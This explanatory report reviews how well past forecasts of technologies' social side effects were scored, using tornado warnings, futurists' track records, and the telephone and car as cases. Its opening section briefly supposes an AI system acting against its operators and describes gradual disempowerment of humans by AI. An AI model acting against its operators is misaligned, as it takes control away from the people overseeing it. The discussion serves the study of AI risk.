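# How Accurately the Social Side Effects of New Technologies Have Been Forecast

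## What a societal side effect is and how a forecast of one is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines and techniques will appear, how many people will adopt them, and what will change as a result. Engineers, novelists, journalists and government panels have published such forecasts since the nineteenth century. The best-remembered forecasts are about gadgets, especially flying cars. But forecasters also predicted effects on society, such as how the telephone would change country life, how television would change elections, and how people would spend their days once machines had taken over factory work.

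Those older forecasts are relevant to a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some warnings about AI describe an attack or an accident, while others describe a slow change in work, politics or culture that harms people without either. If past writers foresaw slow social changes poorly, that may affect how much weight the second kind of warning deserves relative to the first.

### The machine, the sales, the trip and the suburb

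A *societal side effect* is a change in how people live, work, relate or govern themselves that follows from wide use of a technology but is not what anyone built or bought the technology to do. The car shows how a side effect differs from a technology's arrival, adoption and intended use. Someone who predicted in 1880 that inventors would put an engine in a carriage was predicting the car's arrival. Adoption is how many people buy one. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 8,000 registered automobiles in the United States in 1900 and 194,400 in 1908. Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type* gives 901,600 for 1912 from the same series. The intended use is travel, since people bought cars to get somewhere.

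PBS's *Suburban Growth* puts the share of Americans living in suburbs at 12% in 1910 and 52% in 1998. Drivers in 1912 did not buy their cars to bring about that change, and a forecaster could have been right about the car, its sales and the trips people would make in it without foreseeing the growth of suburbs.

A side effect can be expected, though. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. An *unforeseen effect*, by contrast, is an important effect that occurred and that no forecaster in the sample had predicted. Andrews also distinguishes prediction, which identifies the most likely future, from forecasting, which attaches a date to it, and from foresight, which considers several plausible futures.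 Earlier writers seldom distinguished prediction from forecasting, so "forecast" covers both here. A writer who described several possibilities without committing to any did not make a forecast.

### Structural risk and direct threat models

A *direct threat model* describes how an identifiable act or failure, such as an attack, an accident, or a system acting against its operators, causes harm through a short chain of steps. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives, competition or institutions, rather than from any single actor or failure.

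Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts who sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents were looking only at the last step before the harm. Their historical example was the European railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to start and to widen the First World War, even though the trains behaved just as intended. (Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as the two authors point out.)

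*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) offers a usable test in its definition of structural risks. These are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. In the case of the car, removing a drunk driver would prevent the crash, but the suburb would still be built without any one commuter, housebuilder or car company.

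The border is less clear in practice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, where the vehicle detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The chain of causes was short, but many incentives lay behind it. A forecast is scored on the chain that the forecaster described.

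The best-known structural scenario for AI is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step because machines replace them in each. So far, there is little direct evidence on such scenarios. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 software tools that let AI systems act on other programs, called the structural risks of those systems mostly theoretical. The telephone and the car are therefore useful to study, because their side effects have had time to appear.

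### Four tests and four verdicts

Each historical forecast in the sections that follow faces four tests:

- **Direction.** Did the thing move the way the forecaster said it would?
- **Size.** Was the change roughly as large as the forecaster said? A writer who expected the end of the city fails this test if the city lost a tenth of its people.
- **Timing.** Did it happen by the stated date? A forecast without a date can neither pass nor fail.
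- **Stated cause.** Did the technology bring the change about, and by the route the forecaster described?

A forecast is *right* if the direction and every other detail the forecaster committed to were correct. It is *partly right* if the direction was correct but the size, timing or cause was not. It is *wrong* if things moved the other way or the effect never became large enough to matter. A wrong forecast of harm is a *false alarm*. A forecast is *undecidable* if its wording is too vague or the evidence too thin to judge it.

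Suppose an American had predicted in 1910 that most Americans would live in suburbs by 1950 because cars would carry them to work. The direction and size are correct, since a majority did eventually live in suburbs, but the timing is decades too early. The cause is partly correct, for reasons discussed below under attribution. This forecast would be scored as partly right. A real example is the expectation, held by many engineers and policy makers in the 1950s, that the new interstate highways would revive American downtowns. Central cities lost people instead, partly because of the highways, so that forecast was wrong on direction and the other three tests hardly matter.

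These verdicts are the report's own judgements, and the historians and economists who supply the facts might not share them. There is no numerical cut-off for "roughly as large". A second judge would most often disagree about whether a forecast was right or partly right.

### Why the share correct is not the hit rate

Two numbers can summarise a forecaster's record, and people often confuse them. The *share correct* is the share of the forecaster's predictions that came true. The *hit rate* is the share of actual effects that the forecaster had predicted.

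Weather forecasting has the standard illustration. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
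| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, so his share correct was 28%. But 51 tornadoes occurred, and he had warned of 28 of them, a hit rate of 55%. Finley preferred a third figure, 96.6%, which counted every "no tornado" as a prediction too. Always saying "no tornado" would have scored 98.2% by the same method. The share correct therefore depends heavily on which statements one counts as predictions.

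The 23 tornadoes Finley missed occupy the most important box for judging forecasts of side effects. They don't appear among his hundred warnings, and are in the table only because people recorded tornadoes whether or not he had forecast them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the telephone's effects on society. A *retrospective technology assessment*, a study that compares old predictions about a technology's effects with the later record, normally starts from the predictions. Researchers using this method can find every false alarm in their documents but will miss any effect that nobody predicted.

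To estimate a hit rate, researchers have to start with a list of important effects drawn up by historians or economists, then search the old documents for forecasts of each one. Which effects belong on the list is a matter of judgement. Nurmi (2007), in *Categorical Forecasts*, also points out that the hit rate ignores false alarms, so a forecaster can raise it simply by forecasting more events. For example, a writer who announced in 1950 that television would change everything, for better and for worse, would have a very high hit rate.

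The two figures lead to different advice for anyone weighing warnings about AI. If the share correct is low, any particular scenario on today's list deserves less credence. A low hit rate implies that serious effects will probably be ones missing from the list, so it is not a reason to relax.

### The Brier score, and why old forecasts do not fit it

Modern forecasters often state a probability, and the Brier score is a standard way to measure its accuracy. Brier proposed it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The tutorial *Brier Score* gives the version now usual for yes-or-no events, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

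Say that a forecaster gives 90% to an event that does not happen. The score is 0.9² = 0.81. A more cautious colleague who said 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25. Had the event happened, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the cautious one 0.25 again. (Brier's original formula adds the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it does not", so it runs from 0 to 2, and the 90% miss would score 1.62.)

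The score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Brier complained that forecasters "play the system", choosing a forecast for the score it would earn instead of saying what they expected. Squaring the error removes the incentive to do this. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.30 by claiming certainty.

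None of this helps to score a magazine article from 1900 whose author wrote "will", or perhaps "is likely to", and gave no number. Reading every "will" as 100% would score the author on a confidence level that the historian made up. Some long-range forecasts do include probabilities. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. However, those forecasts concern states and weapons, and the earliest were made more than a century after the telephone was invented.

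### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes how he looked for systematic studies of old forecasts and commissioned a new study. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies, and he gives seven reasons, including missing probabilities.

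Vague wording is the most familiar obstacle to scoring a forecast. Some old forecasts are specific enough to check. One from 1972 put the carbon dioxide concentration at 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1987 predicted that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. But a 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If "wide" means thousands of people, the date falls decades earlier than if it means billions. A 1983 forecast said that large corporate farms run by absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000, but did not define "large" or "significant". Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast still counts as true or false when every reasonable reading gives the same answer. The verdicts in later sections follow that rule and mark the remaining forecasts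 "undecidable".

A forecast can also be precise and still hard to check. The commissioned study found two sources for a 1967 prediction about the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Their figures differed substantially, and one started at age 15.

The third obstacle is the lack of confidence levels. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if the claims were made with 50% confidence, but badly if they were made with 90%. The fourth is the lack of a baseline to show how hard the questions were. In Philip Tetlock's political forecasting tournaments, every question had a fixed set of answers, so he could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" who picked at random. Old predictions rarely allow this comparison, which weakens the "partly right" verdict in particular, because a trend can go up or down and a coin flip would pass the direction test about half the time.

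Fifth, forecasters who expect no check have little reason to be careful, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the most prominent long-range studies he looked at had never been checked by the people who made or paid for them. Newspaper forecasters surely had even less reason to be careful. Sixth, hardly any study can show why some forecasts did better than others, because that would take a randomised trial of forecasting methods or something close to it. Last, Muehlhauser doubted that he could learn much about his own organisation's forecasts from those of people with different training who were answering different questions. The same doubt applies to using forecasts about the motor car to judge forecasts about AI.

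These problems rule out ranking forecasters and make small differences between percentages meaningless. They matter less for coarser questions, such as whether writers of the time mentioned an effect at all and whether they predicted its direction correctly.

### Attribution, selection and self-defeating forecasts

Three further difficulties matter more for side effects than for most other predictions.

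*Attribution* means showing that the technology, and not something else that changed at the same time, caused a social change. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of American central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17% while metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72%. Cars and highways are an obvious explanation, but Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, names several others supported by research: racial preferences, crime and blight, and the desegregation of city schools. Simply comparing cities that have many highways with cities that have few would also be misleading, because fast-growing places built more highways.

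Baum-Snow addressed this problem with a *natural experiment*, in which a technology reaches some places or people earlier or to a greater extent than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In 1947 federal officials approved a plan for a national highway network to link distant cities and serve national defence, not to help local commuters. A city's growth in the 1940s does not predict how many highways the plan gave it, so Baum-Snow could compare 139 metropolitan areas using their planned highways. He found that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18%. Without the interstate system, he calculated, central cities would have grown by about 8%. Highways explain roughly one-third of the shift away from the centre, so the imaginary forecaster of 1910 gets only partial credit for identifying the cause.

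Freeways led people to move to the suburbs in more than one way. The textbook account is that faster commutes let people live farther out. Using a model of Chicago, Brinkman and Lin (2022) estimate in *Freeway Revolts!* that a third of freeways' effect on central-city decline came from making the neighbourhoods around them worse places to live, largely by cutting them in two.

The effect of cars on cities, as opposed to that of roads, is hard to isolate because spread-out cities also lead people to buy cars. *Cars make cities less compact*, a VoxEU article by Ostermeijer and colleagues, addresses this problem with data on 123 cities around the world. It uses the fact that only some countries had a commercial carmaker in 1920, and that these carmakers later lobbied at home for roads and low car taxes. It estimates that about 20 more cars per 100 inhabitants lowers a city's population density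 by about 35% in the long run. One objection is that the same companies lobbied against public transport, which could have made cities less dense whether or not more people bought cars. Still, this evidence is far better than the evidence for most claims about what a technology did to family life or politics. When such a claim rests only on two changes having happened at the same time, the test of stated cause remains undecided.

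*Selection* is a problem because the predictions people remember and quote may not be typical. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting feasible list a few old predictions that look prescient, and writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Both lists can be accurate, but neither shows how such forecasts usually turn out. A favourite line in this field is "the important prediction is not the automobile, but the parking problem", from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1965 essay "Future? Tense!", as quoted in a forum thread, *Asimov on science fiction*. The line defines a side effect well, but it is not evidence about forecasting, because Asimov already knew about parking problems when he imagined what a writer of 1880 might have foreseen. The remedy is to take whole documents where they survive and score every prediction in them, including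 the dull and embarrassing ones.

A *self-defeating forecast* is a warning that fails because people acted on it. The sociologist Robert Merton described the idea in 1936, and Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates it with the twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. The warnings helped spur advances in farming that made the famine unlikely. Judged only by whether the famine happened, they were false alarms. But the same idea could excuse any failed warning, so a forecast counts as wrong unless there is evidence that particular people acted on the warning and thereby changed the outcome. If there is, the forecast counts as undecidable, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the warning had been ignored.

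This difficulty probably affects warnings of attacks and accidents more than warnings of social change, because attacks and accidents have short causal chains and people can more easily find a specific way to prevent them. For example, engineers can switch a brake back on. Simply counting false alarms may therefore make forecasters of direct dangers look worse than they were.

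## Counts of past technology forecasts and the share that came true

Since the 1970s, several researchers have gone through old predictions about technology and counted how many came true. Most report the share that were correct, which is usually between a third and a half. Few of the counts separate predictions about machines from predictions about their effects on society. In those that do, the social predictions were less accurate.

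### Wise's American predictions, 1890 to 1940

George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Some were about new techniques and others were about the effects of techniques. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, Wise collected many forecasts that were clear enough to judge, sorted them into 18 fields such as computers and factory automation, and worked out the percentage right in each. (Neither the textbook nor Wise's abstract gives the total number.)

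Forecasts about new materials were the most accurate, with 78% of 18 right, and those about housing were the least accurate, with 18% of 22. The median across fields was 45%, and the middle half of the fields lay between 38% and 51%. With about 20 forecasts in a field, changing one verdict moves the percentage by about five points, so small differences between fields mean little. Overall, fewer than half the predictions were right, even though Wise counted those still "in the process of fulfilment" in 1976 as correct.

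The textbook calls these results "much better than chance", but, as with most old forecasts, there is no baseline for how many would have come true by chance.

Forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

Wise found that predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. His abstract gives no percentages for the two groups, and the textbook does not mention the comparison, so neither source shows how large the gap was. The pattern has exceptions, such as a 1982 report on early home computer networks, then called videotex, which predicted social effects more accurately than the technology (see the section on home computer networks).

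### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

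The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts correct. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and no more than half in any of the other eight fields. The forecasts rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the "pervasive business use of computers", while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among those rated lowest.

In the abstract, Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, and nothing else in their data explained the difference. Shorter-range forecasts and forecasts using quantitative methods were more accurate in their study too.

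Albright scored whether inventions appeared, so the results don't show that forecasts of AI's social effects deserve more trust than most. "Pervasive business use of computers" counts as a success whether computers cut office jobs or added them, and Kahn and Wiener could have scored 100% on this list without foreseeing a single side effect. Even "new techniques for keeping physically fit", an item closer to daily life, predicts techniques rather than a change in how people live, and it was among the items on which the judges agreed least.

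The list is better evidence about confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. The statement is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90–95% of the items to come true, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" ones that they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so their confidence in the main hundred items should have been higher than that. If they gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

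### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and he wanted to check a common reply, that past thinkers had predicted the future badly. He chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

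Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and scored every prediction it could find as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for the technical predictions and for all predictions together. The middle column below, which covers the economy and culture, is the total minus the technical predictions. The table includes only predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those scored as ambiguous.

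| | Technical capability | Economy and culture | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 171 of 389 (44%) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology, which fits Wise's finding and gives a rough estimate of the gap. Asimov's 73% is based on only 15 predictions, so Clarke's 11-point difference is more reliable. The middle column probably also includes predictions about prices and sales, which are not side effects.

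Part of the gap may exist because some inventions never arrived, rather than because the writers misjudged society. A prediction that flying cars will empty the cities is wrong if flying cars never appear. Suppose every prediction in the middle column had depended on an invention with a 51% chance of arriving. A score of 35% would then mean the writers were right about the effect in 69% of the cases where the invention did arrive (0.35 ÷ 0.51). The true figure is lower to the extent that they were writing about machines that already existed. Predictions about the telephone, television and the internet are better tests of social forecasting because those technologies did arrive.

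Karnofsky judged the record acceptable. Asimov impressed him by writing in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens, though Asimov also wrongly expected ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke seemed solid to him and Heinlein seemed unserious. He argued that if writers guessing casually were right nearly half the time, the far more careful work on the future of AI deserves consideration.

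Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He reviewed the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. By his count, 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions came true, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Several others were too vague to score. For contrast, he added a few people he remembered as accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at 50%. He acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

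Luu and Karnofsky were looking at different people and different kinds of statement. Luu's futurists were famous for bold claims. Arb included every prediction it could find in the writers' essays, even some very safe ones, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky also noted that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting.

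Arb's percentages also exclude near misses. Counting those as failures lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. All three are still far above Luu's figures for the futurists.

Judges can also disagree about the same predictions. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu checked that list and got 7%. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years as incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore one Asimov article. The model's scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions both had found, and were generally harsher.

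A sympathetic judge can therefore count a very high share of predictions as correct. The Wilson Quarterly describes a count by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, who found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* at least partly right. These totals are not much use for comparing forecasters. The difference between technical and social predictions in Arb's data is more trustworthy because the same team scored both, although social predictions tend to be vaguer and may have been harder to score.

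Luu's explanation for the failures is more useful than his percentages. His weaker forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and plotting the figures would have shown that growth was roughly constant or slowing. The people Luu rated highly knew their subjects in depth, which seems to conflict with Wise's finding about expertise, but Luu picked them knowing they had done well.

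### Machines and consequences in "Toward the Year 2018"

The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired a commission on the year 2000 for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In its first published work, Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), he wrote that predicting the social future was "relatively easy". He thought the main problems of 2000 were already visible, including the loss of privacy, crowding and fragile political institutions, and that new gadgets would not radically change daily life before then. People did still worry about privacy and political institutions in 2000, but Bell's expectations were so broad that it is hard to imagine what would have proved them wrong.

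A year later the Foreign Policy Association, an American educational organisation, published *Toward the Year 2018*, in which experts described the technology they expected in fifty years. The Harvard historian Jill Lepore reread the book in 2018. She concluded in *What 2018 Looked Like Fifty Years Ago* (Lepore, 2019) that most of the machines its contributors expected had appeared, but that most of those machines had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated in 1968".

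The individual chapters support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Charles DeCarlo of IBM (Lepore gives his first name as Carlos) correctly expected very small computers and wrongly expected a universal language. He also trusted American institutions to absorb new technology "without basic damage" to the country's values. Lepore calls this terribly wrong, but there is no agreed measure of such damage, so the forecast is undecidable by the tests used here. Thomas Malone, an atmospheric scientist, gave broad climate modification a more than 50% chance of success by 2018. That forecast, which was about technology, failed. The demographer Philip Hauser overestimated the world's population by two billion, but his forecast was not about technology.

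Two of the best technical forecasters said very little about social effects. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs foresaw that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers almost as widely as they used the telephone. "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess," he added. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, described how a researcher in 2018 could combine people's purchases, school records and social security files without leaving a desk. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so but declined to speculate about how society would balance knowledge against privacy.

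Neither man made a false prediction about effects, so their silence would lower the hit rate but not the share of predictions that were correct. A count like Wise's therefore misses much of Lepore's complaint that people built the machines without thinking hard about the consequences. Her essay is also limited, since it discusses only some of the contributors and includes no counts.

Lepore blames the choice of experts. In an interview, *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (Arizona Public Radio, 2018), she said that many contributors expected their devices to help with hunger, inequality or political division, and that she would instead ask historians, literature professors and activists. The French thinker Jacques Ellul made a similar complaint some years before the book appeared. According to the blog post *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological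 Future?*, he read predictions by Russian and American scientists for the year 2000 and found only platitudes whenever they strayed from their specialties. The suspicion is reasonable, but it assumes that people who study society can predict it.

### Social scientists against simple statistics

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists could predict such change. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues invited researchers to forecast twelve monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. The teams first saw 39 months of past data. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts for the year from May 2020. Six months later, after receiving the newer data, 120 teams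 submitted 546 forecasts for the remaining six months.

The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, in which a series moves from its latest value in steps like those it took in the past.

The tournaments' measure of error was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecaster's average miss by the average miss from assuming, in the data from before the tournament, that each month would be the same as the last. A score of 1 means the two averages are equal, and higher scores are worse. In the first tournament, the teams' average scores ranged from 1.04, for stated beliefs about women and careers, to nearly 6 in the hardest domain.

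The social scientists beat all three statistical methods in only one of the twelve domains in the first tournament, and in five in the second. They did significantly better than the public in four domains: life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender bias. Their forecasts of polarisation in the second tournament were less accurate than a straight-line projection. Even when the organisers kept only the five best teams in each domain, a straight-line projection had less error about half the time.

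Teams that used past data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler models beat complicated ones. Published research on the topic and experience of earlier tournaments each helped a little, while confidence made no difference. These findings favor specialists more than Wise's result did, but the effects were small.

The pandemic makes these results hard to generalise. Forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead, but here the errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, because several measures jumped early in the pandemic and then moved back towards normal. The teams might do better in a calmer year, but their task was easier than Pierce's or Pool's in one respect, because the organisers told them which twelve things to forecast. Someone forecasting a side effect has to think of it first and then say that the technology will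 cause it.

The preprint *Predicting progress* describes a later tournament that followed 520 people for three years as they forecast global trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. The tournament mainly examined whether people who recognise the limits of their knowledge forecast better. Three years is still short compared with the decades over which the car changed cities.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

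Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered much longer periods. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose events that were uncommon but not far-fetched. Over 25 years, the event occurred for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

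On 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.05, and the other forecasters had 0.08. A forecaster who always gave the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15, compared with 0.17 for a forecaster who always gave the average frequency.

The researchers also counted how often forecasts above and below 50% turned out right. The share correct and the hit rate can be calculated from those counts by treating any forecast above 50% as a prediction that the event would happen. The table combines all three time horizons.

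| | Share correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 51 of 66 (77%) | 51 of 69 (74%) |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 46 of 83 (55%) | 46 of 111 (41%) |
| Borders, specialists | 56 of 74 (76%) | 56 of 152 (37%) |
| Borders, others | 110 of 151 (73%) | 110 of 324 (34%) |

When border specialists called a change likely, they were right three times out of four, almost as often as the nuclear specialists. But they gave a probability above 50% to only 37% of the border changes that occurred. A study that scored only their positive predictions would therefore have greatly overstated their accuracy. Even the 37% figure covers only changes that the researchers thought to ask about.

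These numbers are less solid than they look. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear success, so the 69 cases in the first row are repeated judgements of just three countries by a small group of forecasters. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked easy questions in a calm period. They take the result as evidence that some long-range political forecasting is possible, but leave open how much.

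A nuclear test is an identifiable act by a government, often after years of visible preparation, and it is clear whether one has happened. Most side effects, such as changes in family life, don't happen at a definite moment.

Better evidence on long-range forecasts will take time. A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) on dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, one aim was to see how accuracy on short-term questions relates to people's long-term forecasts. The first short-term questions now have answers.

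## The telephone and the motor car, 1876 to 1940

In 1976, eight years after Ithiel de Sola Pool made his own forecast for 2018, he and his research group studied how accurately earlier writers had predicted the telephone's social effects. The study was for a series of MIT seminars marking the invention's centenary. The group collected what developers, journalists, reformers, historians and sociologists had written between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's effects on crime, farm life, the growth of cities and other subjects, and compared their expectations with what happened. The group first reported the work in the 1977 essay "Foresight and Hindsight". In *Forecasting the Telephone*, Pool (1982) expanded it into a full retrospective technology assessment and used it to ask what makes a forecast succeed.

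### The builders of the network as forecasters

The people building the telephone system made the best forecasts. In March 1878, when most customers leased telephones in pairs joined by a single wire, Alexander Graham Bell wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company. He described wires running from houses, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, with further lines joining the offices of different cities. Pool attributed such successes to a mix of technical and commercial judgement. The builders had to consider what customers would pay for as well as what the equipment could do. Journalists and reformers, who had no such need, expected the telephone to defeat crime, a forecast made by neither the developers nor experts in law enforcement.

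Bell had another advantage: he was describing something that he and his partners meant to build. So was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose 1885 charter declared that its lines would link American towns to one another and, by cable, to the rest of the known world. *Social Aspects of Communication Development*, a 1932 lecture, presents the charter as a "vision of the future", but it was also a business plan, which the company spent the next decades carrying out.

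Other insiders also misjudged the telephone. Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the Patent Office, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". A year later William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Orton was judging by what he could see at the time, when his company had more than seven thousand offices and its traffic had grown by over 300% in ten years. Technical knowledge and commercial experience were evidently not enough for an accurate forecast when the forecaster worked in the older technology.

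Pool was more disturbed that historians, social scientists and journalists had published very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's effects on society. They therefore probably foresaw only a small share of those effects, even if most of their forecasts were correct.

### Lonely farms and tall offices

The forecast that the telephone would defeat crime was exaggerated, because crime continued, however much the telephone helped the police. Householders could use it to call a constable, but it also helped some criminals, such as bookmakers, who could take illegal bets without leaving home.

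The hope that telephones would make farm life less lonely was more accurate, though only partly right. Pounds (1926), in *Consequences of the Telephone*, an excerpt from an admiring book, described millions of farm families emerging from isolation. By then the United States had more than 17 million telephones, or one for every seven people. Pounds was looking back, however, and gave the telephone only part of the credit. His examples also depend on the motor car, since the village carpenters and mechanics he described followed work over a wide area and drove home at night.

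Forecasts about cities are harder to score because the telephone could both concentrate cities and spread them out. In 1908 John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued that skyscrapers depended on the telephone. Without it, he said, messengers would need so many lifts that little room would be left for offices. Pounds made the same claim about office buildings that held tens of thousands of people by day and a few score at night. By contrast, Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, expected the telephone to greatly help cities spread, because people who could order goods and do business by wire would have less reason to live near the centre.

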